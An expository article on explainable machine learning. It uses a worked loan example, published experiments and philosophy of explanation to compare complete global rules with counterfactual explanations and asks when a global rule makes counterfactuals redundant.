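# Global and local explanation of predictor functions, and when a global explanation makes counterfactuals redundant

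## Predictors, global explanations and counterfactual explanations

A predictor is a function that takes the description of a case and returns an answer, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a patient's risk of diabetes is high or low. Two common ways to explain a predictor are global explanations and counterfactual explanations. A global explanation describes how the predictor behaves over all the cases it could be given. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a single case that would have changed the answer, for instance that the applicant would have got the loan with £15,000 more in yearly income. Someone who has a full and usable global explanation can work out what the predictor would have returned for any altered case, and so seems not to need separate counterfactual explanations.

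Most predictors now come from supervised learning, in which a computer fits a function to examples with known answers. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write the fitted function as h(x) = y, where x is a list of feature values and y is the target. A feature is one part of the input, such as income or age, and an instance is a complete input, with a value for every feature. The task is classification when y comes from a fixed list of labels and regression when y is a number on a continuous scale.

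The predictor, written f from here on, is the function, and the model is the system that computes it, including its code and weights. Two models with nothing in common internally can compute the same predictor, as a printed table and a neural network do if they agree on every input. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) predicted law students' first-year grades using a neural network with three input features, one output score and 941 weights. The network's input-output behaviour is the pairing of features with scores, and its internal workings are the computations that use those weights. In *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) call explanations "external" if they link features to outputs and leave out the internal states. Global and counterfactual explanations of a predictor are both external in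 this sense, and neither establishes how the model arrives at its output.

### A loan rule with eight cases

Suppose a lender looks at three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a steady job (x1), savings (x2) and a guarantor (x3), meaning a person who promises to repay the loan if the applicant does not. The lender approves applicants who have both a job and savings, and also anyone who has a guarantor:

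f(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 and x2) or x3

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, there are eight possible instances.

| Instance | Steady job (x1) | Savings (x2) | Guarantor (x3) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | no | no | no | refuse |
| (0,0,1) | no | no | yes | approve |
| (0,1,0) | no | yes | no | refuse |
| (0,1,1) | no | yes | yes | approve |
| (1,0,0) | yes | no | no | refuse |
| (1,0,1) | yes | no | yes | approve |
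| (1,1,0) | yes | yes | no | approve |
| (1,1,1) | yes | yes | yes | approve |

The formula and the table are two ways of writing the same predictor. Each is a complete rule, meaning a global explanation that determines the output for every instance in the region it covers, which here is all eight rows. A lender could also publish a complete rule for only part of the table, such as applicants without a guarantor.

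### Global and local

A local explanation accounts for the output on one instance. "We refused you because you have neither savings nor a guarantor" is local because it explains the decision for the applicant at (1,0,0), and another applicant might need a different explanation. A global explanation is not specific to any one applicant.

The word "global" has a second use that can mislead. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) separates the two uses. An explanation is global in the conditional sense if it applies to any instance that satisfies it, and global in the categorical sense if it explains the whole classifier. Asher and colleagues follow the conditional usage when they count as global any set of feature values that guarantees an output wherever it occurs. A loan officer's remark that a guarantor is always enough is global in this sense, but it covers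 only four of the table's eight rows. We can't work out from it what happens to an applicant with a job, savings and no guarantor. To deduce counterfactuals in general, we need an explanation that is global in the categorical sense and also complete.

### "Why?" and "why this rather than that?"

Someone who asks why the lender refused usually has an alternative in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work in philosophy and psychology and concluded that people explain an event relative to some other event that did not happen. Their questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, even when they leave Q unspoken. Miller's example is the question why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since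 being hot would explain that just as well. Miller also cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who disagree and hold that some why-questions ask about a plain fact and have no foil.

An explanation needs to cover less when it only has to distinguish the outcome from a specific alternative, called a foil. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to point to the six legs. Without the foil, the explanation would also have to cover eyes, wings and whatever else the label depends on. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) argue that contrastive explanations should be taken seriously in machine learning partly because they are simpler to produce than complete or global ones.

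A foil is an alternative output, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes an alternative input. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, a 2024 paper on decision support, notes that people often conflate the two. The confusion is harmless when a lender can only approve or refuse, because a refused applicant has just one possible foil, but it matters once there are three outputs. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) describe a classifier that chooses an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a mild day, with a friend who likes climbing, it picks the mountain. If the foil is the beach, the explanation is that the day is not hot. If the foil is the cinema, the explanation is that the friend likes climbing, and the classifier would have picked the cinema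 if she had preferred reading. The instance is the same in both cases, but the foil determines which change the explanation mentions.

### The standard form of a counterfactual explanation

The form of counterfactual explanation in general use goes back to Wachter and colleagues and has two parts. The first gives the output and the values that certain features had. The second gives the output that would have followed if those features had had other specified values and all the remaining features had stayed the same. In their loan example, the applicant had an income of £30,000 and would have been offered a loan with an income of £45,000.

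Many such statements are true of any one refusal, so Wachter and colleagues prefer those that describe a "closest possible world", the smallest change that brings about the other output. To find one for a trained model they hold the weights fixed and search for an input x′ that makes the following quantity small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The original instance is x and the desired output is y′. The first term grows as f(x′) moves away from y′, and the second grows as x′ moves away from x. They raise the weight λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. For the distance d, they suggest summing the changes in all features, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies in the data. This tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to read.

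The choice of distance d can greatly change the counterfactual. One law student in Wachter and colleagues' data had a grade average of 3.1 and an entrance-exam score of 39, and the network predicted slightly better than average results. The search looked for the nearest values that would have made the prediction exactly average. Under ordinary squared distance, it returned a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Under the weighted distance, it left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 34. Wachter and colleagues do not claim that one distance is right for every purpose, and they often favour giving a person several different counterfactuals rather than only the nearest.

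Counterfactual explanations became popular largely because they don't describe the model's internals. When Wachter and colleagues wrote about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, lawyers disagreed over whether it gave people a right to an explanation. Companies did not want to disclose their algorithms, and it was doubtful that disclosure would help, because leading networks had more than ten million parameters and human working memory holds around seven items. A counterfactual can be a single sentence about a person's income, which is easy to understand and doesn't disclose the algorithm.

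A counterfactual explanation can be given without access to the model's internals, but finding one may require that access. Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals with the optimisers used to train neural networks. They credit the search's efficiency to the fact that such models are differentiable, so whoever runs it needs more than a list of past decisions. Later methods need less information. *ACE* (2025) considers a bank that rents its model from another company, sees only "approve" or "reject", and may have to pay for each query. Its algorithm searches for counterfactuals using only these decisions and tries to use few queries.

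The Court of Justice of the European Union has since given counterfactual explanations some support. Its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the case of a customer in Austria whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that a complex formula alone is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It added that the national court could find it sufficient to tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. Research has also kept growing. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 widely used counterfactual methods on 18 datasets. Nearly all of this work is local, and Amgoud and Cooper found only one notable earlier contribution on global counterfactuals.

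### Sufficient reasons, contrastive reasons and relevant features

Three further terms let us say exactly what an explanation does and does not fix. Their definitions follow *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024).

A *sufficient reason* for an instance is a set of its feature values that fixes the output whatever values the other features take. Much of the literature calls it an abductive explanation. For the applicant at (1,0,0), "no savings and no guarantor" is a sufficient reason for the refusal because the lender refuses such applicants with or without a job. "No savings" alone is not a sufficient reason, because the lender approves the applicant at (1,0,1), who also has no savings.

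A *contrastive reason* for an instance is a set of features that can change the output if their values change and the rest stay fixed. For (1,0,0), savings are a contrastive reason, since (1,1,0) gets the loan. The guarantor is also one. The job is not, since (0,0,0) is refused too. A set of features is sufficient exactly when the remaining features are not a contrastive reason. Savings and guarantor together suffice for the refusal because changing the job, the only remaining feature, cannot reverse it.

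Contrastive reasons are very similar to counterfactual explanations. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that the two coincide if distance is measured by the number of features that change (Hamming distance). However, a contrastive reason only lists features, while a counterfactual in Wachter's form also gives their new values. This hardly matters for yes/no features, but an applicant who is told only "income" does not learn that an income of £45,000 would have changed the decision.

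A predictor's *relevant-feature set*, also called its minimal global sufficient reason, is the smallest set of features whose values determine the output for every input. For the lender it is {x1, x2, x3}. If the application form also included a question about car ownership, and the lender ignored the answer, the set would stay the same. An instance can have a great many minimal sufficient reasons, and (1,1,1) has two, "job and savings" and "guarantor", but Bassan, Amir and Katz proved that a predictor has only one relevant-feature set. They also showed that a feature belongs to this set exactly when changing that feature alone changes the output for some instance. For the lender, changing the job feature does so at (0,1,0), savings at (1,0,0), and the guarantor at (0,0,0).

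This set is global, but it does not fully specify the lender's rule. A lender who required all three features and a lender who accepted any one of them would have the same relevant-feature set as the lender in the table, but the three lenders would not all make the same decision on (1,0,0). In practice the set may be even less informative, because it often includes nearly all of the model's features.

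### The redundancy claim

A complete rule entails every counterfactual about the predictor in the region it covers. A counterfactual changes an instance x to x′ and states the output f(x′), but the rule already determines f at both points if both lie in that region. Someone who knows the lender's rule and can apply it therefore learns nothing new about the predictor when told that (1,0,0) would have got the loan with a guarantor. An applicant who knows only that counterfactual can't work out the rule, because it gives two rows of the table, and 64 different predictors on three yes/no features agree with those rows. Even a complete description of f is not enough to determine whether the applicant could find a guarantor, or whether a steady job would in time produce savings, because these questions are about the world rather than the predictor.

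How useful the claim is for explaining a real predictor depends on four things. The first is whether the global explanation is complete. A ranking of features by importance is a global explanation, but it does not determine the outputs, so it entails few or no counterfactuals. The second is which premises must be added to the rule. At (1,0,0), changing either savings or guarantor alone reverses the refusal, and the rule gives no reason to mention one before the other. The third is how much work the deduction takes. Anyone can look through eight rows, but thirty yes/no features give more than a billion instances. The fourth is whether a rule short enough to use exists. Asher and colleagues are not hopeful about this in general, and warn that exact logical explanations may be too complex for people to understand, or even to write down in readable form.

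## Deriving counterfactuals from a complete rule

Someone who holds a rule as short as the lender's can deduce its counterfactuals without searching a trained model. The deduction has five steps:

1. Write the rule in a form that returns an output for any input, such as a formula, a table or a decision tree.
2. Fix the instance x and work out its output f(x). Then fix the foil, the output that the person asking had in mind.
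3. Find the inputs for which the rule returns the foil.
4. Rank those inputs by their distance from x.
5. Compare the nearest ones with x, and state which features differ and what their new values are.

When a predictor has more than two possible outputs, different foils lead to different inputs in step 3, as with Amgoud and Cooper's outing classifier. Step 4 needs a distance, which the rule does not include. For yes/no features, the simplest choice is the Hamming distance, which counts the features that differ.

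### Two applicants, one rule

The applicant at (1,0,0) has a steady job but no savings or guarantor. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same function and instance as its running example, without the loan story. The rule returns a refusal for this applicant, so the foil is approval, which is the output in five rows of the table. Here are those rows with their distances from (1,0,0) and from a second applicant, (0,0,0), who has no job, savings or guarantor.

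| Instance the lender approves | Differs from (1,0,0) in | Distance | Differs from (0,0,0) in | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | savings | 1 | job, savings | 2 |
| (1,0,1) | guarantor | 1 | job, guarantor | 2 |
| (0,0,1) | job, guarantor | 2 | guarantor | 1 |
| (1,1,1) | savings, guarantor | 2 | job, savings, guarantor | 3 |
| (0,1,1) | job, savings, guarantor | 3 | savings, guarantor | 2 |

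Two approved rows tie for nearest to (1,0,0), so this applicant would have got the loan with either savings or a guarantor. As before, the minimal contrastive reasons are {x2} and {x3}, and the minimal sufficient reason for the refusal is {x2=0, x3=0}.

For (0,0,0), the nearest approved row is (0,0,1), so a guarantor would have changed the decision. Savings alone would not, because the lender also refuses (0,1,0). They would help this applicant only in combination with a job. "With savings you would have got the loan" is therefore false for this applicant but true for one who differs only in having a job. A counterfactual is local even when it comes from a global rule, because whether it is true depends on the applicant's other features.

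A guarantor is a safer recommendation than savings, because every row with a guarantor ends in approval. Amgoud and Cooper call new feature values a "credulous" reason if they change the output for the instance in question, and a "sceptical" reason if no instance with those values has the old output. For (1,0,0), savings are only a credulous reason, while a guarantor is a sceptical one. Amgoud and Cooper prove that methods that look for the nearest alternative under some distance, as nearly all published ones do, return credulous reasons. These are not guaranteed to be sceptical, and for some instances no sceptical reason exists.

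The deduction can also reveal a counterfactual that a lender would rather not mention. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, describe a classifier that accepts loan applicants who are employed and are either male or property owners. Alice, an applicant, is employed but is neither male nor a property owner, so she is rejected. The five steps give two nearest alternatives, owning a property and being male. A bank that picks its own counterfactual can tell Alice only about the property, but anyone with the complete rule can find both. Asher and colleagues call a decision overdetermined when several minimal changes would reverse it, and they warn that a model's owner can then hide a bias by choosing a counterfactual that leaves it out.

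Longer rules need a better method than listing rows. In a decision tree, each path from the root to a leaf is a list of conditions, so step 3 needs the inputs that meet every condition on a path ending in the foil. The tool in *ReasonX* (2026) uses these path conditions and can return single instances, a contrastive rule, or a whole region.

However, a path may not be a minimal reason, because it can include conditions that don't affect the decision. Suppose the lender's tree tests for a job, then savings, then a guarantor. The path for (1,0,0) is "job, no savings, no guarantor", even though the job has nothing to do with the refusal. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) argues that explanations taken from supposedly interpretable models, including decision trees, can be arbitrarily redundant, and that these models also need formal explanation.

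### Closest possible worlds

Philosophers worked out the logic of nearest alternatives long before anyone applied it to classifiers. In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) started from F. P. Ramsey's suggestion that we judge an "if" sentence by adding the condition to our beliefs and checking whether the conclusion then holds. He extended this test to conditions we know to be false by also adjusting any beliefs that conflict with them. He then turned the test into a definition of truth, in which "if A, then B" is true if B holds in the possible world where A is true and which otherwise differs least from the actual world.

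Which world is nearest is often vague in ordinary conversation, but much more definite for a classifier. Asher and colleagues treat every possible input as a world, with the instance as the actual world, and measure the similarity between worlds by the distance between inputs. To check "if the applicant at (1,0,0) had had savings, the lender would have approved", we go to the nearest row with savings, (1,1,0), and read its output. They observe that a counterfactual, on this account, is essentially the same as an adversarial perturbation, a smallest change to an input that changes a classifier's output.

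Stalnaker assumed that there is always one nearest world. David Lewis allowed ties, and required the conclusion to hold in all the nearest worlds. Suppose we claim that the applicant at (1,0,0) would have got the loan if exactly one of the three answers had been different. Three rows are equally near, and the lender approves two of them but refuses (0,0,0). Lewis would reject this claim and accept only the weaker one that the applicant *might* have got the loan. On Stalnaker's view, either "would have got the loan" or "would not have got the loan" must be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, he later responded to such cases by saying that similarity between worlds is vague, so it can be indeterminate which of the two is true.

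Work on classifiers has mostly followed Lewis on this point. In Liu and Lorini's logic, a counterfactual holds if the nearest instances that satisfy its condition all have the stated output. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva use this to define a *closest-world counterfactual explanation*. They take all the instances with a different output that are nearest to the original in Hamming distance, describe each by its differences from the original, and join the descriptions with "or". For (1,0,0) the result is "savings or a guarantor". The same counterfactual is false for (0,0,0). The nearest rows with savings or a guarantor are then (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and the lender refuses the applicant at (0,1,0).

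Adding a condition to a true closest-world counterfactual can make it false, unlike adding one to a general statement in a rule, and this difference easily misleads people. If every applicant with a guarantor gets a loan, so does every applicant with a guarantor and no job. But in Stalnaker's example, a match would light if someone struck it, but not if it had soaked in water overnight and someone then struck it. Similarly, at (1,0,0), the applicant would have got the loan with savings, but not with savings and no job. Both statements are true because the first assumes that the applicant keeps the job. In Asher and colleagues' version, a person would get a loan with an income of €100,000, would not get it with that income and a conviction for serious fraud, and would get it after all if a court then overturned the conviction and the person received a medal. Someone who acts on a counterfactual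 can't tell from the sentence which of these unspoken conditions matter, but can check if they have the rule.

Sometimes there is no nearest world. If a lender approves every income above £45,000 but not £45,000 itself, then for every income that qualifies there is a smaller one that also qualifies. Lewis raised the same difficulty about a line one inch long. No world where the line is longer than an inch is the closest, because the line could always have been longer by a smaller amount. Stalnaker replied that in most contexts such minute differences don't count. For incomes, it is enough to work in whole pounds or pence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, the difficulty cannot arise with finitely many worlds, so it does not affect the lender's eight rows.

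### How the two kinds of reason determine each other

A sufficient reason explains why a predictor gave its output, and a contrastive reason explains why it didn't give a different one. For a single instance, the complete list of either kind is enough to work out the other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive reasons, and vice versa. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss one of those sets.

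This follows because, as noted earlier, a set of features is sufficient exactly when the features outside it are not a contrastive reason. If a set shares no feature with some contrastive reason, that reason lies entirely outside the set, so the output can still change. If the set shares a feature with every contrastive reason, none lies entirely outside it, so the output cannot change while the features in the set are held fixed.

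The 2020 proof instead uses Reiter's 1980s work on fault diagnosis. It combines the instance's feature values with the statement that the model's output differs from the one it gave, which produces a contradiction. A minimal sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that preserves the contradiction, and a minimal contrastive reason is a minimal set whose removal eliminates it.

Both loan applicants bear the theorem out.

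| Applicant | Minimal contrastive reasons | Minimal sufficient reasons for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | {savings}; {guarantor} | {no savings, no guarantor} |
| (0,0,0) | {guarantor}; {job, savings} | {no guarantor, no job}; {no guarantor, no savings} |

For (1,0,0), a hitting set must contain both savings and the guarantor, so there is one sufficient reason. For (0,0,0), it must contain the guarantor and either the job or savings, so there are two. The pair {job, savings} is not a closest-world counterfactual, because it takes two changes and adding a guarantor takes one, but it belongs in the list because neither change works without the other. Recording only the nearest change would give "no guarantor" as the sufficient reason, but that alone does not guarantee a refusal.

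The theorem can also be used to check reasons found by eye. The 2020 paper's running example is a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The user skips long items, reads short ones that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short item by a known author that starts a new thread, the paper gives "short and new thread" as the only minimal sufficient reason. The contrastive reasons are {length} and {thread, author}, since the user would skip a long item and would also skip a follow-up by an unknown author. Their minimal hitting sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}, so "short and by a known author" is also a minimal sufficient reason. This matches the tree, in which the user reads every short item by a known author, whether or not it starts a new thread.

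### Counterfactuals that hold over a region

"Savings or a guarantor" correctly describes the rows nearest to (1,0,0), but it makes no promise about rows further away. An applicant who gains savings and loses the job ends up at (0,1,0) with another refusal. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva therefore propose *conjunctive counterfactual explanations*, which state what has to stay the same as well as what has to change. Each has three parts:

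- a minimal set C of features to change;
- a *witness* y, which is the original instance x with new values for the features in C and has a different output;
- a *support* S, which is a set of features that must keep their original values.

The guarantee is that f(z) = f(y) for every input z that agrees with y on C and with x on S, whatever values the remaining features take.

The applicant at (1,0,0) has two such explanations. If the applicant gains savings and keeps the job, the lender will approve with or without a guarantor, so the support is {job}. If the applicant gains a guarantor, the lender will approve regardless of job or savings, so the support is empty. A change with empty support is sceptical in Amgoud and Cooper's sense, because it works for everyone the lender refuses.

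To construct a conjunctive counterfactual, we first find a minimal contrastive reason. We start with every feature as a candidate for change and drop each in turn if changing the remaining candidates can still reverse the decision. At (1,0,0), we can drop the guarantor and then the job. That leaves savings, and changing it gives the witness (1,1,0). Next we find a sufficient reason for the witness's output. We hold all its features fixed, then release each unchanged feature in turn if approval stays certain. The job must stay fixed because the lender rejects (0,1,0), but we can release the guarantor because the lender approves both (1,1,0) and (1,1,1).

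This last stage doesn't need to test the changed features. If approval were certain without holding one of them fixed, we could return that feature to its original value and still have an approval, so the set of changes would not have been minimal. The paper proves that this construction always works, and that the sets of changed features are the same as the minimal contrastive reasons. The new form adds the witness and the support. It doesn't need a distance measure, so at (0,0,0) both "a job and savings" and "a guarantor" count as counterfactuals.

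Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva tested the method on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features, taking up to 200 instances from each, or 3,755 predictions in total. They explained tree ensembles, which add up the scores of 50 small decision trees for each class, and small neural networks, which had hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and at most 1,121 parameters. Automated solvers checked each guarantee against the model itself.

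| Conjunctive counterfactuals | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions explained | 3,755 of 3,755 | 3,755 of 3,755 |
| Seconds per explanation, mean / median | 2.098 / 0.500 | 0.310 / 0.076 |
| Features to change, mean / median | 1.972 / 1 | 2.064 / 1 |
| Features to hold fixed, mean / median | 8.240 / 7 | 20.577 / 17 |
| Average share of features left free | 58.3% | 17.4% |
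| Explanations that cover only the witness | 0.2% | 21.8% |

Listing every closest world was much harder. The researchers tried it only on the tree ensembles, where it hit the five-minute limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases. Among the finished cases, the median number of closest worlds was 19, but the largest was 17,697, which would give an applicant an "or" statement with far too many parts to use.

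The guarantee was much weaker for the neural networks. A typical explanation required one feature to change and 17 others to stay the same, and about one in five covered no instance besides the witness. This was partly because many witnesses lay very close to the boundary between two outputs. When the researchers chose witnesses further from the boundary, the share of free features rose to 22.2% and the share of explanations that covered only the witness fell to 11.8%. The share of free features for tree ensembles is inflated because it counts features that the ensemble never uses. Among the features in use, 48.9% were free. In the extreme case, an ensemble used only one of 58 features, and that feature was not free, but the other 57 were counted as free, giving a share of 98.3%.

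The paper also compares conjunctive counterfactuals with three methods that each return a single altered instance: DiCE, Growing Spheres, and an implementation of Wachter and colleagues' search. On tree ensembles, the conjunctive counterfactual changed no more features than DiCE's answer in 87.24% of cases, Growing Spheres' in 95.31%, and the Wachter method's in 100%. For the networks, the figures were 79.92%, 97.24% and 99.73%. The Wachter method altered about 20 features on average, but this comparison puts it at a disadvantage because it minimises the total size of the changes rather than their number.

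DiCE was faster on tree ensembles, averaging 0.483 seconds, and it sometimes found counterfactuals with fewer changes. On one dataset of DNA sequences, it changed an average of 4.20 features in the neural network's inputs, compared with 6.12 for the conjunctive method. A conjunctive counterfactual is minimal only in that none of its changes can be dropped, so a different, smaller set of changes may exist.

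DiCE also made some unnecessary changes. The researchers computed a sufficient reason for the output of each instance it returned. In 22.6% of cases for tree ensembles and 9.2% for networks, the sufficient reason left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed, so the new output would have been the same without that change.

### What the counterfactuals leave open

Three yes/no features give eight rows, and each row can end in approval or refusal, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each time the applicant at (1,0,0) learns the outcome of another row, the number of possible rules halves. The refusal and one counterfactual give the outcomes of two rows, which leaves 64 rules.

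| What the applicant at (1,0,0) knows | Rows fixed | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal | 1 | 128 |
| The refusal and one counterfactual | 2 | 64 |
| The refusal and both closest counterfactuals | 3 | 32 |
| The same, and that there are no other closest counterfactuals | 4 | 16 |
| The refusal and both conjunctive counterfactuals | 6 | 4 |
| The complete rule | 8 | 1 |

The applicant can infer the fourth row from what the list leaves out. If savings and a guarantor are the *only* single changes that would have reversed the decision, then losing the job would not have reversed it, so the lender refuses (0,0,0). Without an assurance that the list is complete, the applicant cannot infer this row, and 32 rules remain.

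One of the 16 rules is "approve anyone with savings or a guarantor". A lender who followed it would ignore jobs, yet would give this applicant the same refusal, the same closest counterfactuals and the same sufficient reason as the lender in the table. The two lenders differ on (0,1,0), an applicant with savings but no job or guarantor. So "savings or a guarantor" can be correct as a closest-world statement and still be mistaken for the lender's complete rule. Another of the 16 rules would refuse an applicant who has a job, savings and a guarantor.

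Conjunctive counterfactuals rule out more of the possible predictor functions because each guarantee covers several rows. Taken just as guarantees, the two for (1,0,0) determine the outcome for every applicant except those with neither a job nor a guarantor.

The gap widens quickly as features are added. With ten yes/no features there are 1,024 rows, and someone who knows an instance's output and the effect of changing each feature on its own knows 11 of them. Those 11 rows are consistent with 2¹⁰¹³ possible rules, so recovering the rule from counterfactuals requires counterfactuals for many different instances.

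## Whether a counterfactual adds anything once the rule is known

In the other direction, the argument that a complete rule makes counterfactual explanations redundant has two premises:

1. A complete rule and an instance x together entail every counterfactual explanation of f(x) within the rule's region.
2. An explanation that someone can already deduce adds nothing for that person.

It follows that a counterfactual explanation adds nothing for someone who has the rule, knows x and can carry out the deduction.

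Premise 1 follows from the definition of a complete rule. Premise 2 is less secure, because "adds nothing" can mean that the counterfactual gives the person no new information about the predictor, that it gives no new understanding of why the model returned its output, or that it has no use in a conversation. A counterfactual can add nothing in one of these senses and still add something in another. For example, someone who knows the rules of chess can in principle deduce that a position is lost, so a teacher who points to the exposed king gives them no information they couldn't have deduced, but may still help them understand the position.

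For a predictor, premise 1 is enough to show that the counterfactual contains no new information. Whether it can add understanding depends on what an explanation is, which philosophers of science have argued about since the 1940s.

### Explaining by deduction

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the deductive-nomological model of explanation ("nomological" roughly means "lawful"). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes it, to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction requires. For example, Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the Sun, and their present positions and velocities together entail where Mars will be later.

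The lender's refusal of the applicant at (1,0,0) fits the same pattern:

- **Rule:** the lender approves an applicant who has a job and savings, or who has a guarantor, and refuses everyone else.
- **Conditions:** this applicant has a job, no savings and no guarantor.
- **Conclusion:** the lender refuses this applicant.

Hempel thought that such an argument gives understanding because it shows that, given the laws and the circumstances, we should have expected the event. The argument contains no counterfactual. If explaining an event is only showing that we should have expected it, a counterfactual is redundant for understanding as well as for information.

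The lender's complete rule covers people who never applied as well as those who did. It is not a law of nature, but Hempel needed laws for this same feature. He contrasted the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the statement that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. The second may be true, but it doesn't explain why any particular member is bald. Hempel never found a satisfactory test for telling the two kinds of statement apart. "Everyone who applied with a guarantor last March got a loan" is like the school board statement, since it only records what happened.

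Michael Scriven objected that many good explanations contain no law. On his view, saying that a knee hit the desk and caused the inkwell to tip over is enough to explain the spill. Hempel replied that the word "caused" implies a regularity linking such knocks to such spills, and that without this implication the sentence would merely report one event after another. The same disagreement arises over counterfactual explanations. "You would have got the loan with savings" may explain the refusal on its own, or only because it hints at a rule.

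Some philosophers, including Scriven and Bradford Skow, hold that causes explain events, while laws explain only why those causes are causes. On their view, the applicant's lack of savings or a guarantor explains the refusal, and the rule explains why that lack matters. Someone who knows the rule and the applicant's details still has both parts of the explanation.

A more damaging problem for the model is that some valid deductions don't explain anything. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and Garcez, 2021) repeats a well-known example: every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones regularly takes them, so John Jones avoids pregnancy. The premises may be true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are not why he avoids pregnancy.

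The deduction about the lender has a small version of this flaw. It mentions the applicant's job, which we already know is irrelevant. To detect an irrelevant premise, we have to ask what would have happened if it had been false. Counterfactuals therefore have a place in explanation as a test of relevance, but the complete rule already contains the result of that test.

### Explaining by answering "what if?"

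James Woodward's interventionist account makes this test part of the definition of an explanation. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, a causal explanation of why a variable E has the value e requires three things:

- a true causal generalization, E = f(C);
- the actual value of C, from which e follows;
- answers to what-if questions, meaning that the generalization correctly gives how E would change if C changed.

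The change to C must be an intervention, meaning it affects E only through C, as in a well-run experiment. The deduction about John Jones fails as an explanation because he would not get pregnant even if he stopped taking the pills.

The generalization need not be a law. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, describe a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and fertilizer X₂ that it receives:

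Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here U stands for unknown sources of error. The equation explains the plant's height if it correctly gives the effect of some changes in water and fertilizer, even though it is nothing like a law of nature. A complete rule for a predictor easily meets this standard. Anyone with access to the model can intervene on a feature by editing one entry in the input and rerunning the model, and the rule will always give the right output.

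White and Garcez apply Woodward's account to machine learning. They argue that a satisfactory explanation consists of a generalization that relates the prediction to the features, and counterfactual instances that the generalization supports. In their example, a bank's system refuses Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate with an income of $32,000, and would have accepted him with $35,000. He can't tell from this counterfactual whether his salary made no difference until it reached exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. He also can't tell how important each cause is relative to the others, or how they interact. They add that physicists would not accept counterfactual instances in place of the equations behind them.

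Even so, a lone counterfactual often seems to explain something. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" is a reasonable explanation, because it calls to mind a generalization that most people already half know, that glass breaks when something hits it fast enough. "If the Earth had been much more massive, the window would not have broken" can be just as true, since stronger gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground before it reached the window. But on its own it is baffling, because it doesn't suggest a generalization until someone mentions gravity.

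Counterfactuals about income resemble the one about the slower ball. An applicant who hears that £15,000 more would have secured the loan will probably infer that the lender wants higher incomes in general. This may be wrong, because learned predictors can respond to their features in irregular ways. Hitchcock and Woodward illustrate a similar problem by adding a term to Galileo's law relating the height of a fall to its duration. The term is zero at a few chosen heights, so the new equation is right at those heights and wrong in between. They conclude that it explains nothing, and suggest requiring a generalization to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. A list of correct counterfactuals doesn't meet this requirement unless something also settles the cases in between.

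If a counterfactual helps understanding by suggesting a generalization, someone who already has the correct generalization doesn't need it. This is the best argument that a counterfactual is redundant for understanding.

White and Garcez nevertheless ask for counterfactual instances as well as an equation, and one good reason is that their equations are approximate. Their method, CLEAR, fits a regression equation to a model's behaviour near one instance and also finds counterfactuals by querying the model itself. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. If the person had been married, the network would have given 0.57, but CLEAR's equation estimated 0.61. The counterfactual added information here because the equation was off by 0.04, whereas a complete rule would have given 0.57.

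### Depth, and what a complete rule leaves out

Explanations also differ in depth, which for Hitchcock and Woodward depends mainly on how wide a range of changes a generalization holds under. Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height, but it would fail if the Earth's mass changed or if someone dropped the object on Mars. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they still hold after such changes and explain the fall more deeply. They also make the remark about a more massive Earth a sensible explanation of the unbroken window.

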